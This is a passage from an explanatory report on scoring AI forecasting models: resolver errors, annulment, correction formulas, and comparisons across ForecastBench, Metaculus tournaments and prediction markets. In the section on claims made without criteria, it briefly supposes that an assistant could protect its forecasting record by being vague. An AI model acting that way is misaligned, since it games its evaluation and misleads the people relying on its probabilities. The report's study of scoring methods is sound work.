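| Report the true probability | −0.500 | −0.550 |
| Clamp to between 9.1% and 90.9% | −0.504 | −0.545 |
| Report the probability of a recorded Yes | −0.505 | −0.543 |

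The order in the last column is the reverse of the order in the middle one. The differences are small because few of these events are close to certain. Some AI models give extreme answers much more often. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether cancer trials would be completed, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0 or 100 for 85% of them. If just one such answer disagrees with the recorded outcome, the average log score is minus infinity, whether the model or the resolver was wrong.

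A researcher who uses the log score should therefore decide in advance how close forecasts can be to 0 or 1, and apply that limit to every model. Otherwise the ranking may depend on which developers had already limited their models' forecasts.

### When the criteria are narrower than the headline

A forecaster can score poorly even when every outcome is recorded correctly, if a question's headline doesn't match its resolution criteria. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 100 questions as their headlines state them, but a fifth of the events that an ordinary reader would count do not meet the criteria.

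| Forecast | Questions | Yes to the headline | Yes under the criteria | Share of Yes under the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 8 | 40% |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 24 | 60% |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 40 | 40% |

The model has a Brier score of 0.200 and a calibration term of zero when scored on the headline events. When it is scored on the recorded outcomes, the Brier score is 0.220 and the calibration term is 0.012, nearly five times the most that random errors of 5% could add. A model with the same information that also allowed for the narrower criteria would have forecast 20%, 40% and 60%, and scored 0.208. Of the 0.020 increase, 0.012 therefore comes from forecasting the headline events instead of the narrower ones, and 0.008 comes from the narrower events being harder to predict with this information.

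The table would be exactly the same if the resolver had missed a fifth of all qualifying events. The scores don't show whether the resolver missed events or the criteria excluded them, so somebody has to read the ten questions on which the headline and the record disagree. If the resolver missed events, the researcher should correct the outcomes. If the criteria excluded them, the outcomes are right, and the researcher should check whether the model saw the criteria.

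Tests of trading skill have the same problem. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a Polymarket question about whether forces would enter Iran by 30 April, which resolved to Yes after an ambiguous event. One statistical test classed traders who had bought No as "unskilled losers". The paper calls this misleading because they were responding to public information about an unclear criterion. According to the paper, no known test separates skill at predicting the event from skill at predicting how the resolver will read the rule.

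### Annulment changes the right forecast

An annulled question has no score, so a forecaster should give the probability of Yes among the cases that are not annulled. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a clear Yes, a 50% chance of a clear No and a 20% chance of something in between. If the resolver counts unclear cases as No, the right forecast is 30%. If it counts them as Yes, the right forecast is 50%. If it annuls them, the forecast is scored only in the other 80% of cases, so the right forecast is 30/80, or 37.5%.

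| Treatment of unclear cases | Expected Brier for 30% | For 37.5% | For 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as No | **0.210** | 0.216 | 0.250 |
| Annul | 0.240 | **0.234** | 0.250 |
| Count as Yes | 0.290 | 0.266 | **0.250** |

Three forecasters with identical views about the world could have given these three forecasts, and which of them came first would depend only on how the scorer treated unclear cases. This is a good reason to state the treatment in the criteria.

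Annulment leaves the right forecast unchanged if it removes the same fraction of Yeses and Noes. A government shutdown that stops a statistical agency from publishing may come close to this, since the shutdown does not depend on the figure the agency would have published. Annulment can change the right forecast when the outcome affects whether the data appear. For example, a company might have a 60% chance of meeting its sales target and withhold its figures half the time when it misses. Of every 100 such questions, on average 60 resolve to Yes, 20 resolve to No and 20 are annulled. The right forecast for scoring is then 75%, because 60 of the 80 scored questions resolve to Yes, though an investor should still use 60%.

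Researchers also remove some questions themselves. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) drops a Kalshi market on AI models because the rule did not specify which ranking decided the outcome, and plausible rankings can disagree on a given day. This exclusion is sensible if the researcher based it on the wording alone. A researcher who looks for ambiguity only after seeing the scores will tend to find it in questions where a favoured model did badly. Even a fair exclusion limits the result to clearly worded questions, and the model's users may ask vaguer ones.

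### Could errors explain the scores in Bosse and colleagues' test?

Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 in this test and GPT-5 had 0.149. The estimated error rate of 4.9% includes questions that should have been annulled as well as questions resolved incorrectly. Assuming that every error is a reversed answer gives the worst case, because removing a question can never change the gap between two models by more than reversing its answer could.

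If the errors were random and the two models' forecasts were equally extreme, the true gap would be 0.015/0.9, or about 0.017, slightly larger than the recorded one. Random errors could have created the whole gap only if GPT-5's average extremity were 0.30 higher than Gemini's, as it would be if GPT-5 typically forecast 5% or 95% where Gemini forecast 28% or 72%. But Gemini's forecasts seem to have been the more extreme. Its published interval is wider (0.123 to 0.146, compared with 0.141 to 0.157 for GPT-5), so its scores varied more from question to question, as one would expect from more extreme forecasts. Random errors have therefore probably made Gemini's lead look smaller than it is.

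Errors that favour one model are more serious. Changing a recorded answer from Yes to No changes a model's score on that question by 2p − 1, where p is the model's forecast probability of Yes, so it changes the gap between two models by twice the difference between their forecasts. At a 5% error rate, about 75 of the 1,499 questions would have the wrong recorded answer. To erase a gap of 0.015, all 75 errors would have to favour Gemini, and the two models' forecasts on those questions would have to differ by an average of 15 percentage points.

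This is unlikely but possible, because Gemini 3 Pro was also the main resolver. Its forecasts used research that GPT-5 had done, which rules out shared search habits as an explanation. But if Gemini tends to read a phrase such as "formally announce" in a particular way, it may have used the same reading to forecast and resolve the question. Bosse and colleagues report that Gemini came first in all 10,000 of their bootstrap samples (random redraws of the questions), but those samples reuse the recorded answers, so they cannot reveal such a bias. Checking by hand the questions on which the two models' forecasts differ most would be more informative, since errors there have the largest effect on the gap.

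Errors in the recorded outcomes could more easily account for smaller gaps. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini by 0.006, and errors could erase that lead if they all favoured GPT-5 and the two models' forecasts differed by an average of 6 points on the affected questions. In another experiment on 500 of the questions, Bosse and colleagues gave Gemini additional research and forecasts on three to five related subquestions, and its score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. An average difference of 9 points on the affected questions would be enough to erase this improvement, which appeared in only 94.4% of bootstrap samples.

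The models' absolute scores are far less certain than their ranking. The next table shows the scores after removing the effect of random errors, at the estimated error rate and at both ends of its interval. The calculation assumes an average extremity of 0.7 for both models, which is compatible with their published figures and corresponds to typical forecasts of 18% or 82%.

| Assumed error rate | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gap |
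|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (as reported) | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.015 |
| 1.6% | 0.127 | 0.142 | 0.015 |
| 4.9% | 0.111 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| 9.8% | 0.081 | 0.100 | 0.019 |

The possible error in either model's score is several times the gap between them, but the gap itself hardly moves.

Outcome errors are a poor explanation for the gap between the models' average forecasts, which were between 37% and 42%, and the 29.2% of questions that resolved to Yes. If the errors were random, the true gap would be larger, because random errors pull the recorded share towards 50%. At a 5% error rate, a recorded share of 29.2% implies a true share of 26.9%. Even if all of those errors were missed events, the true share would be only 34.2%. For an average forecast of 37% to be right, the resolver must have missed 21% of the events that happened. A random sample of 100 questions would then contain about eight missed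 events, but the expert found one. Missed annulments would also explain little of the gap. If 4% of the questions needed annulment and the resolver had recorded No for all of them, removing them would raise the share of Yes to about 30.4%.

The models' probabilities were almost certainly too high on average, possibly because the models gave too much weight to large institutions' announced schedules. An average error of at least 7.8 percentage points adds at least 0.006 to the calibration term, which is nearly half of Gemini's total of 0.013.

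### Correcting the scores

If the error rates are known, a researcher can remove their average effect. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived the method for training classifiers on data with some wrong labels. Let S(Yes) be the score that a forecast would receive if the answer were Yes, and S(No) the score if it were No. The corrected score is

recorded Yes: [(1 − f) × S(Yes) − m × S(No)] / (1 − m − f)

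recorded No: [(1 − m) × S(No) − f × S(Yes)] / (1 − m − f)

Recording errors mix the scores for Yes and No in known proportions, and the formula undoes the mixing. Suppose the truth is Yes, the forecast was 98% and both error rates are 5%. The corrected Brier score is −0.053 if the resolver records Yes, which has a 95% chance, and 1.014 if it records No, which has a 5% chance. Neither number means much alone, but their average weighted by those chances is 0.0004, the correct score for a 98% forecast of an event that happened.

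In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) apply this formula to probability forecasts and prove that reporting the true probability is again the best strategy. However, the corrected scores vary more between questions. For events with a 98% chance, their standard deviation is about twice that of scores based on correct outcomes, so a researcher needs about four times as many questions for the same precision.

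The method requires that the two error rates add up to less than 100% and that, given the true answer, the errors don't depend on the forecast. Natarajan and colleagues also assume a bounded score, such as the Brier score. The log score is bounded only if forecasts are kept a minimum distance from 0% and 100%.

A researcher who only wants a fair ranking can use a simpler correction. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), a text on the mathematics of combining models with data, proves that one can add the observation error to the forecast before scoring it. For a Yes/No question, this means replacing each forecast p with f + (1 − m − f)p. In the earlier example, 98% becomes 93.2% and 93% becomes 88.7%. Their expected Brier scores against the faulty record are then 0.0634 and 0.0654, which restores the right order. The correction also limits the log score's penalty,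 since a forecast of 100% becomes 95% and can never lose more than 3.0. A researcher who wants to report what the models would have scored on correct outcomes should still use the first method, because the simpler correction does not estimate those scores.

Both corrections need error rates, which usually come from an audited sample. Meteorologists have made such corrections for some time. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* uses gold-standard data or expert opinion to estimate how often observers misreport tornadoes and aircraft icing, then adjusts forecasters' skill scores. A small audit gives only a rough estimate of the error rates. If about 29 of the 100 questions in Bosse and colleagues' audit were true Yeses and the resolver missed one, the miss rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 18%.

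Liu and Chen estimate the error rates without any verified answers. If three resolvers answer every question, the researcher can count how often one chosen at random answers Yes, how often two chosen at random both do, and how often all three do. These three frequencies determine both error rates and the true share of Yes, provided the researcher knows whether Yes or No is the more common answer. The method also requires the resolvers' mistakes to be independent. Three AI agents that use the same search engine may all miss the same tenth of events. They would then agree about those events, and the method would estimate that they had missed none.

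Using one error rate for every question can also make scores badly wrong, because resolvers are more likely to be right about famous events and models are more likely to be confident about them. Suppose a model gives 98% to each event in a famous group, 98% of them happen, and the resolver makes no mistakes. Correcting for a 5% error rate that comes from obscure questions would give an average Brier score of −0.032, but Brier scores can't be negative. A negative average over many questions is a warning that the assumed rate is too high for that group. It would be better to estimate separate rates by subject, or by whether the AI resolvers agreed.

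Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, propose an alternative score that varies less. They calculate the probability of each true value given what was observed, and average the ordinary score over those values. For a Yes/No question, this requires a probability for the event before the recorded outcome is known. Weather records can supply one for a temperature or a rainfall total. For a one-off political question, that probability is what the forecasters disagree about. Using the base rate instead would give skilled forecasts worse scores. With a base rate of 30% and 5% of outcomes recorded wrongly, a model that correctly gives 98% to a group of events would get an expected score of 0.162 instead of 0.020.

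Correction matters most when the quality of the record changes. Ferro warns that changes in observation quality can mask real changes in forecasting performance. They can also make performance appear to change when it hasn't. For example, if a model has a true Brier score of 0.110 and an average extremity of 0.7, and a benchmark's resolver improves from 5% errors to 2%, the model's recorded score improves from 0.134 to 0.120 even though its forecasts are no better. That 0.014 difference is almost as large as the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

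### Scoring under each defensible reading

All these corrections assume that each question has one true answer, which the resolver may have missed. Where the criteria allow two reasonable answers, as in the question of whether Zelensky wore a suit, there is no error rate to estimate. The researcher can still calculate and publish the scores under each reading.

The effect of a few disputed questions is easy to calculate. Suppose a benchmark of 200 questions contains three disputed ones, and two models' forecasts differ by 40 percentage points on each. Reversing one answer changes the gap in total score by 0.8, so reversing all three can change the gap in average score by up to 0.012. A model with a lead of 0.03 would stay ahead however the disputed questions were resolved, but a model with a lead of 0.01 might not. If one decision settled several questions, as the vote on the Iran deal did,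 the researcher should reverse those answers together.

Fezzi does something similar for a whole dataset. The main outcome is whether a Phase 3 cancer trial was completed or stopped early. Among 434 stopped trials, the recorded reason was lack of efficacy in only 15.7% and trouble recruiting patients in 28.1%. Somebody who wants to know whether the treatments work might reasonably leave out the trials that ran short of patients or money. Fezzi therefore scores the models under three definitions of the outcome. The last column gives the score of a forecaster who always gives the share of completed trials as the probability.

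| Trials counted as stopped | Trials scored | Completed | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that stopped early | 675 | 75.4% | 0.185 |
| All except those citing recruitment, business or administrative reasons | 578 | 88.1% | 0.105 |
| Only those citing a lack of efficacy | 541 | 94.1% | 0.056 |

The narrower definitions have the same effect as annulling only questions that resolved No, so a constant forecast becomes much harder to beat. For example, GPT-5.5 had a Brier score of 0.129 on the 675 trials when given the full registry record. That score is better than the constant forecast's under the first definition but would be worse under either of the others. Anyone who claims that a model's probabilities are better than the base rate should therefore state the definition used.

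## Comparing scores across platforms, benchmarks and forecasters

A forecaster who gives the base rate on every question gets a different Brier score on each benchmark, because the share of questions that resolve to Yes differs. This forecaster would score 0.207 on the questions from Bosse and colleagues (about 29% Yes), 0.221 on the Yes/No questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament (about 33%) and 0.242 on the Kalshi questions that Kota used (about 41%). The difference between the first and last scores is more than twice the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in the test by Bosse and colleagues.

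### What has to match

Before comparing two scores, a reader should check that the questions had the same criteria and deadlines, that the same kind of resolver applied the criteria, and that unclear cases got the same treatment. The mix of questions also has to match. For example, model B could be better than model A on both easy and hard questions and still get a worse average if A answered mostly easy ones.

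| | Brier score, easy questions | Brier score, hard questions | Share of easy questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.130 |
| Model B | 0.08 | 0.22 | 20% | 0.192 |

Forecasters also need the same information on the same day. If they answer the same questions at the same time, most of these conditions hold automatically. Otherwise, whoever publishes the comparison should list the mismatches. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which compares experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems, lists them in its introduction. The forecasts differ in coverage and date, and each resolution date is the day Metaculus recorded the resolution, which may be later than the event.

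### Prices for the same event on different platforms

Market prices are a common benchmark for AI forecasters, so it matters whether two platforms give the same event the same price. Gebele and Matthes collected 102,275 events from ten platforms, covering 2018 to August 2025. To find matches, they considered only pairs of markets on different platforms that were in the same subject category and open at overlapping times. For each market, software selected the 20 others with the most similar text. A language model then used the rules, sources and cutoff times to compare the outcomes in which each market would resolve to Yes. Two markets are equivalent if those outcomes are identical. One market is a subset of another if all its Yes outcomes are also Yes outcomes for the other. For example, "J.D. Vance wins in 2028" is a subset of "a Republican wins in 2028".

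About 6% of events had a match on another platform, but this includes subsets, so fewer had an exact equivalent. To check the language model's labels, a person labelled two samples of 1,000 pairs. In the harder sample, their agreement was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Gebele and Matthes also compared the criteria and, where they could, the recorded outcomes of pairs labelled equivalent. They found one mistake, in which both the person and the model had labelled the New York temperature markets on Kalshi and Polymarket as equivalent.

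The price comparison covers seven of the platforms. For the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed 2% to 4% away from where they should have been, after trading costs. Suppose Yes costs 60 cents on one platform and No costs 37 cents on another. A trader who buys both pays 97 cents and receives $1 whatever happens, so in theory traders should keep buying until the gap closes.

Gebele and Matthes attribute the price gaps between platforms to trading frictions. A trader who buys opposing contracts on two platforms for a total of 97 cents cannot cancel one against the other, so the money stays tied up until the markets resolve. The 3-cent gain is an excellent return over a week but a poor one over two years. Platforms also use different currencies and serve different countries. As evidence that the gaps don't come from disagreement about the event, they cite the 2024 US presidential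 election, where gaps persisted although everybody had access to the same news.

Frictions can explain why a price gap persists, but not why it appears. Kalshi mainly served Americans and Polymarket mostly did not, so the two groups may have interpreted the same news differently. The election markets also had different resolution criteria. Polymarket's depended on the television networks naming a winner, and Kalshi's on who was inaugurated. The average gap before election night was about 3 cents. Gebele and Matthes treat Kalshi's event as narrower, which would make a somewhat higher price on Polymarket reasonable.

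Different resolvers are another possible cause. Gebele and Matthes calculate that always buying the most profitable equivalent pair would have returned 1,219% over 800 days. Profits that large should attract a lot of money, unless the trades were too small to matter or riskier than they looked. The calculation assumes that every market resolves as its rules state. In the Cardi B dispute, a trader who had bought No on Polymarket and Yes on Kalshi would have received nothing from Polymarket and 26 cents from Kalshi, instead of the expected dollar.

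A gap of this size matters little when scoring AI forecasters. If the right probability is 60% and a platform's price is 63%, using that price adds 0.0009 to the expected Brier score. A pair of markets with different criteria can distort scores far more, as with New York's two weather stations.

### Where benchmarks get their outcomes

ForecastBench takes half of its questions from forecasting platforms and generates the other half from datasets. One dataset question, given as an example in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, according to a database of political conflict. A program writes the question from a template and later looks up the answer, so nobody has to interpret the wording when the question resolves. The dataset's compilers have already decided what counts as a protest. The program always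 uses the latest version of the data, so a revision can reverse an answer after the benchmark has scored it.

Questions from platforms can stay open for years. Under its original rules, ForecastBench scored forecasts on open questions against the previous day's crowd forecast. If f is the model's forecast and c is the crowd's, the provisional score is (f − c)². If the crowd is right, the expected final score is higher by c(1 − c), which follows from the Brier formula in the first section. That amount is the same for every forecaster, so the provisional ranking on that question is correct. If the crowd is wrong, the ranking can be wrong too. Suppose the crowd says 60% and the true probability is 80%. A model that says 80% gets a provisional score of 0.04, while one that copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. Their expected final scores are 0.16 and 0.20, so the model that ranked lower provisionally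 has the better expected score. Karger and colleagues defend the method by arguing that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches.

ForecastBench has since changed its rules. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed the scoring code in August 2026. The main leaderboard now appears to use only resolved market questions, and it subtracts the Brier score of the market price from each forecaster's score. This adjusts for difficulty, since a forecaster is penalised less for missing an outcome that the market also missed. It also gives a score of zero to anyone who submits the market price.

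The published figure is harder to interpret. ForecastBench adds back the market's average Brier score over all its questions and converts the result to an index in which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + market average))

Models are compared with the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Their July 2024 forecasts have an adjusted score of −0.0173 on market questions. Between April and August 2026 their index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although the forecasts had not changed, because newer questions raised the market average from about 0.056 to 0.077. Comparing a model's August index with the superforecasters' April index would have put the model almost five points too low.

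In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. But the humans and the AI systems had answered different questions, two years apart. Dominus estimates that correcting for the mix of easy and hard questions would move the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the age of the human forecasts is a more serious objection than the mix. The institute warns that its statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the comparison would start to go out of date again after a single new round. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but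 the point is sound, since AI systems keep improving after the human forecasts are made.

The information given to forecasters matters even more. ForecastBench showed both the superforecasters and most AI systems a market price from ten days before the forecasts were due. Its own baseline models, run both ways, had a median index of 68.1 with that price and 51.5 without it. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored 70.9. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market's price on the due date, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. A score on these questions therefore depends heavily on how well a model uses an existing forecast.

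In FutureEval, its series of tournaments for AI systems, Metaculus instead hides the human forecasts. In spring 2026 each question was open to bots for 90 minutes, and Metaculus gave its own bots the criteria and fine print. People can interpret awkward questions and annul bad ones, but relying on them limits the number of questions. Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions, or 9%. It also runs MiniBench, a two-week contest of about 60 questions, all written and resolved by software. MiniBench gives quicker results, which Metaculus expects to be slightly noisier.

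KalshiBench, the dataset that Kota used, consists of finished Kalshi markets with their criteria, closing times and outcomes. It takes little effort to use, and its outcomes are probably more consistent than ForecastBench's, because one company decided them all while ForecastBench's come from several platforms. However, to score well, a model has to match Kalshi's reading of the rules even where Kalshi was wrong. The answers are also public. Kota kept only markets that closed from May 2025 onwards, after the training data of the models in that study ended, but a model trained in 2026 may have read about many of those events.

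### A world with no disputed outcomes

A benchmark can avoid outcome errors almost entirely by asking about a simulated world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. The forecaster receives a report on the first 60 turns and answers questions such as whether the Komi civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The program then runs the game to that turn and counts the cities.

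This method produced 4,655 Yes/No questions without a resolver, a news search or a wait of several months. Lee and colleagues can also score forecasts about what would have happened under different conditions, by copying a saved game, giving one civilisation 500 extra gold or a new form of government, and playing on from there. Nobody can score such forecasts in the real world, because only one version of history happens. They also suggest replaying the same game many times from turn 60, so that forecasts could be compared with a frequency instead of a single Yes or No. The starting position would supply the reference class that real events lack.

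In the simulation, the average Brier score of nine models also worsened as the deadline moved further away, from 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for those 210 turns ahead. The second score is worse than answering 50% every time would earn. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so the errors came from forecasting.

Forecasting a Freeciv game is less realistic than forecasting real events. The game's computer players follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to predicting people who adapt. Across 30 models, rankings on the game and on ForecastBench's data questions had a correlation of 0.43, so a model's place on one is only a rough guide to its place on the other. All 4,655 questions come from 11 games, so one early war can settle dozens of them. Because the questions need no interpretation, the benchmark cannot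 test whether a model reads resolution criteria well.

### Skill depends on the subject and the prompt

Even within one benchmark, an average can hide large differences between subjects. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 150 questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, with 25 in each of six subjects. Each model answered once with only the question and its creation date, and once with up to ten news excerpts from before that date. The table shows the four models' average accuracy, meaning the share of questions on which their Yes or No was right.

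| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

The gap between geopolitics and finance is too large to be mostly chance, but it may exist only because more of the geopolitics questions resolved to No. The effects of news are less certain because, with 25 questions per subject, even the largest average change (14 points, for entertainment) amounts to three or four questions per model.

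Karkar and Chopra's examples suggest how news can make a model's forecasts worse. One question was whether applications to "MATS" would open in March. Without news, a model interpreted MATS as an academic programme and correctly answered Yes, but with news it interpreted MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered No. Resolution criteria would probably have prevented the mistake, but the prompts did not include any.

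The study's Brier scores are unreliable because the models seem to have interpreted "confidence" in two ways. The prompt asked for Yes or No and a confidence between 0 and 1, which the researchers scored as the probability of Yes. When given no news, GPT-4.1 answered 22 of 25 geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers had been probabilities of Yes that matched its answers, each right answer would have added at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, for an average of at most 0.34. GPT-4.1 must therefore sometimes have given its confidence in its own answer instead. A model that correctly answers No with 85% confidence in that answer then gets a penalty of 0.72 instead of 0.02. Differences between the models' Brier scores therefore partly reflect how they interpreted the instructions.

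### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's tournaments meet more of the conditions for a fair comparison than most, because people and AI systems answer the same questions and a single resolver decides the outcomes. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The score for each question is

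100 × ln(b / p)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to the recorded answer and p is the probability that the professionals gave to it. Zero means that they gave the same probability, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. For a Yes/No question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The last column translates the average scores into a single example.

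| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but this doesn't show that the teams are equally good. The p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −6.6 to +6.1, so either team could have a real lead of several points. The improvement since 2025 is much clearer. The interval was −28.6 to −11.4 in the second quarter of that year, according to Metaculus, and −4.9 to 2.4 in spring 2026. Easier questions could have contributed to the improvement, since good forecasters give similar answers when the outcome is nearly certain.

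The mix of question types also affects the result. In spring, the bots scored −2.5 on Yes/No questions and −5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but +3.5 on numerical questions. With Yes/No questions alone, the professionals' lead would have been twice as large. Metaculus warns that these samples are small, but a tournament with more numerical questions might have put the bots ahead. The two teams also worked under different conditions, since the professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with one another.

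Metaculus randomly chose the professional forecasters' 100 questions from those it was about to give the bots. It dropped only one of these, for ambiguity, but annulled 29 of the 227 questions that only bots answered. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the questions both groups answered were probably checked more carefully. The comparison between people and bots therefore applies to unusually clear questions.

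A wrongly recorded answer hurts both teams, and the effects cancel only if they gave the same forecast. Suppose an event happens after the professionals gave it 95% and the bots 90%. The bots should score −5.4 on that question. If the resolver records No by mistake, the bots score +69.3, because they gave No twice the probability that the professionals did. Over a hundred questions, that error raises the bots' average by 0.75 points, almost three times the professionals' summer lead.

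A much smaller disagreement could have erased that lead. If the professionals had said 66% and the bots 60% on one of a hundred questions, wrongly changing its answer from Yes to No would have been enough. The 2025 result is far more secure. The professionals led by a total of about 1,860 points over 93 questions, and it would have taken about 25 errors as large as the one in the earlier example, all in their favour, to produce that lead.

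Random errors also favour the team with the less extreme forecasts. Other errors can favour whichever team interprets questions the way the resolver does. Metaculus picks its professional forecasters for their records on its site, so they have had years to learn how its staff interpret criteria. In a contest like MiniBench, where software records the answers, a bot built on the same model as the resolver could have a similar advantage.

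## Scoring probability claims made without criteria

Most probabilities that AI systems give never appear in a benchmark. Someone asks an assistant about a lawsuit or a house sale and gets a percentage, and nobody writes down what would count as Yes. Anyone who wants to score the answer later has to supply the criteria, often after learning the outcome.

### "About 70% likely that the merger goes through this year"

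Suppose a shareholder asks an assistant in March 2025 about the planned merger of two invented companies, Alder and Birch, and gets the answer above. That answer would fail the clarity test because "goes through" could mean that regulators approve the merger or that it legally takes effect, and "this year" could mean by 31 December or within twelve months.

The scorer should save the exact words, the date, the model version and the whole conversation, because the context can rule out some meanings. For example, if the user had asked when the money for their shares would arrive, the claim would not have been about regulatory approval alone. The scorer should also collect every such claim, or a random sample, because people mostly remember the ones that went badly.

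Before looking up the outcome, the scorer writes down every way the user could reasonably have understood the answer in March. Ten people who do not know the outcome then read the conversation, and each chooses one of these readings. They will not all agree, just as people in Eugene disagreed about where rain was forecast.

The scorer checks the news only after that. Regulators approved the merger in November on condition that Birch sell its Spanish business, and the merger took legal effect on 14 January 2026.

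| Reading | Chosen by | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes legal effect by 31 December | 6 | No | 0.49 |
| Has all approvals by 31 December | 2 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Takes legal effect within twelve months | 1 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Takes legal effect by 31 December on the original terms | 1 | No | 0.49 |

The scorer should report 0.49, the score under the most popular reading, along with the range from 0.09 to 0.49. The word "about" matters less, because if it covers anything from 65% to 75%, the main score could be between 0.42 and 0.56.

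Averaging the four scores, weighted by votes, gives 0.37, but this method rewards an assistant for blending the probabilities of different events. If it gave approval an 85% chance and legal effect a 55% chance, its best-scoring answer would be somewhere between the two, which would not be its probability for either event.

The order of the steps matters because a scorer who likes the assistant and already knows that the merger was two weeks late will tend to choose the reading "within twelve months". Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims at 70%, and on 20 of them two fair readings give different outcomes. A scorer who always chooses the reading that gives a Yes will report an average Brier score 0.08 better than one who always chooses the reading that gives a No. If 60 of the other 80 claims came true, the first scorer would count 80% as Yes and call the assistant underconfident, while the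 second would count 60% and call it overconfident.

Some claims will have no reading that most people accept. The scorer can leave these out but should report how many there were, since an assistant could otherwise protect its record by being vague. The user can avoid most of this work by asking the assistant, when it gives the probability, what would count as the merger going through.

### Public predictions about AI

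People who grade public predictions rarely take these precautions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists one hit and four misses among the well-known predictions it had settled by September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, rates the leaders of AI companies much more favorably. Todd judges that what they expected in six months mostly took six to eighteen months.

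Both verdicts can be right, because a prediction that comes true nine months late is a miss in the ledger but only a small error for Todd. The ledger also covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and five is a small sample. One of its misses is the prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that verdict depends on what counts as joining.

A lenient reading can be just as hard to defend. The AI Prophecy Index, a site that uses AI to help grade predictions, confirmed a prediction that AI revenue would pass $100 billion. It counted all the revenue of three cloud businesses, more than $270 billion, while acknowledging that the companies do not report AI revenue separately. Much of that revenue comes from ordinary storage and computing, so the total does not show whether AI revenue passed $100 billion.

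Todd also graded some of his own statements from March 2025, which he points out "weren't formal forecasts". He counted about three as on track and three or four as too slow. His grading is hardly self-serving, but he already knew the outcomes when he decided what the statements had meant.

### When the event is "this answer is correct"

AI models can also give a probability that their own answer to a question is correct. The rule for grading the answer then takes the place of the resolution criteria.

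Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Frankenstein* and answers "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" with 90% confidence, but the reference answer is "Mary Shelley". An exact-match grader marks this wrong, for a Brier score of 0.81. A text-overlap grader gives the answer 0.8 out of 1, because both reference words appear in the answer and two of the answer's three words appear in the reference. With a cutoff of 0.3, the answer passes and the Brier score is 0.01. But the wrong answer "Percy Shelley" also passes, with an overlap of 0.5. An AI judge would probably grade both correctly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI judges as better than text matching at handling paraphrases, but more expensive and open to biases of their own.

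The effect on calibration follows from the formula for outcome errors in the section on calculating scores. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to a set of answers, and 80% of them are correct. An exact-match grader that rejects 30% of correct answers would mark 56% of the set as correct, making the model look very overconfident. A loose overlap grader that accepts every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones would mark 88% as correct, making the same model look underconfident.

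Nobody seems to have published calibration errors for the same answers under several graders. The closest experiment, in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026), measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC is closer to refinement than to calibration, since halving every confidence figure would not change it.

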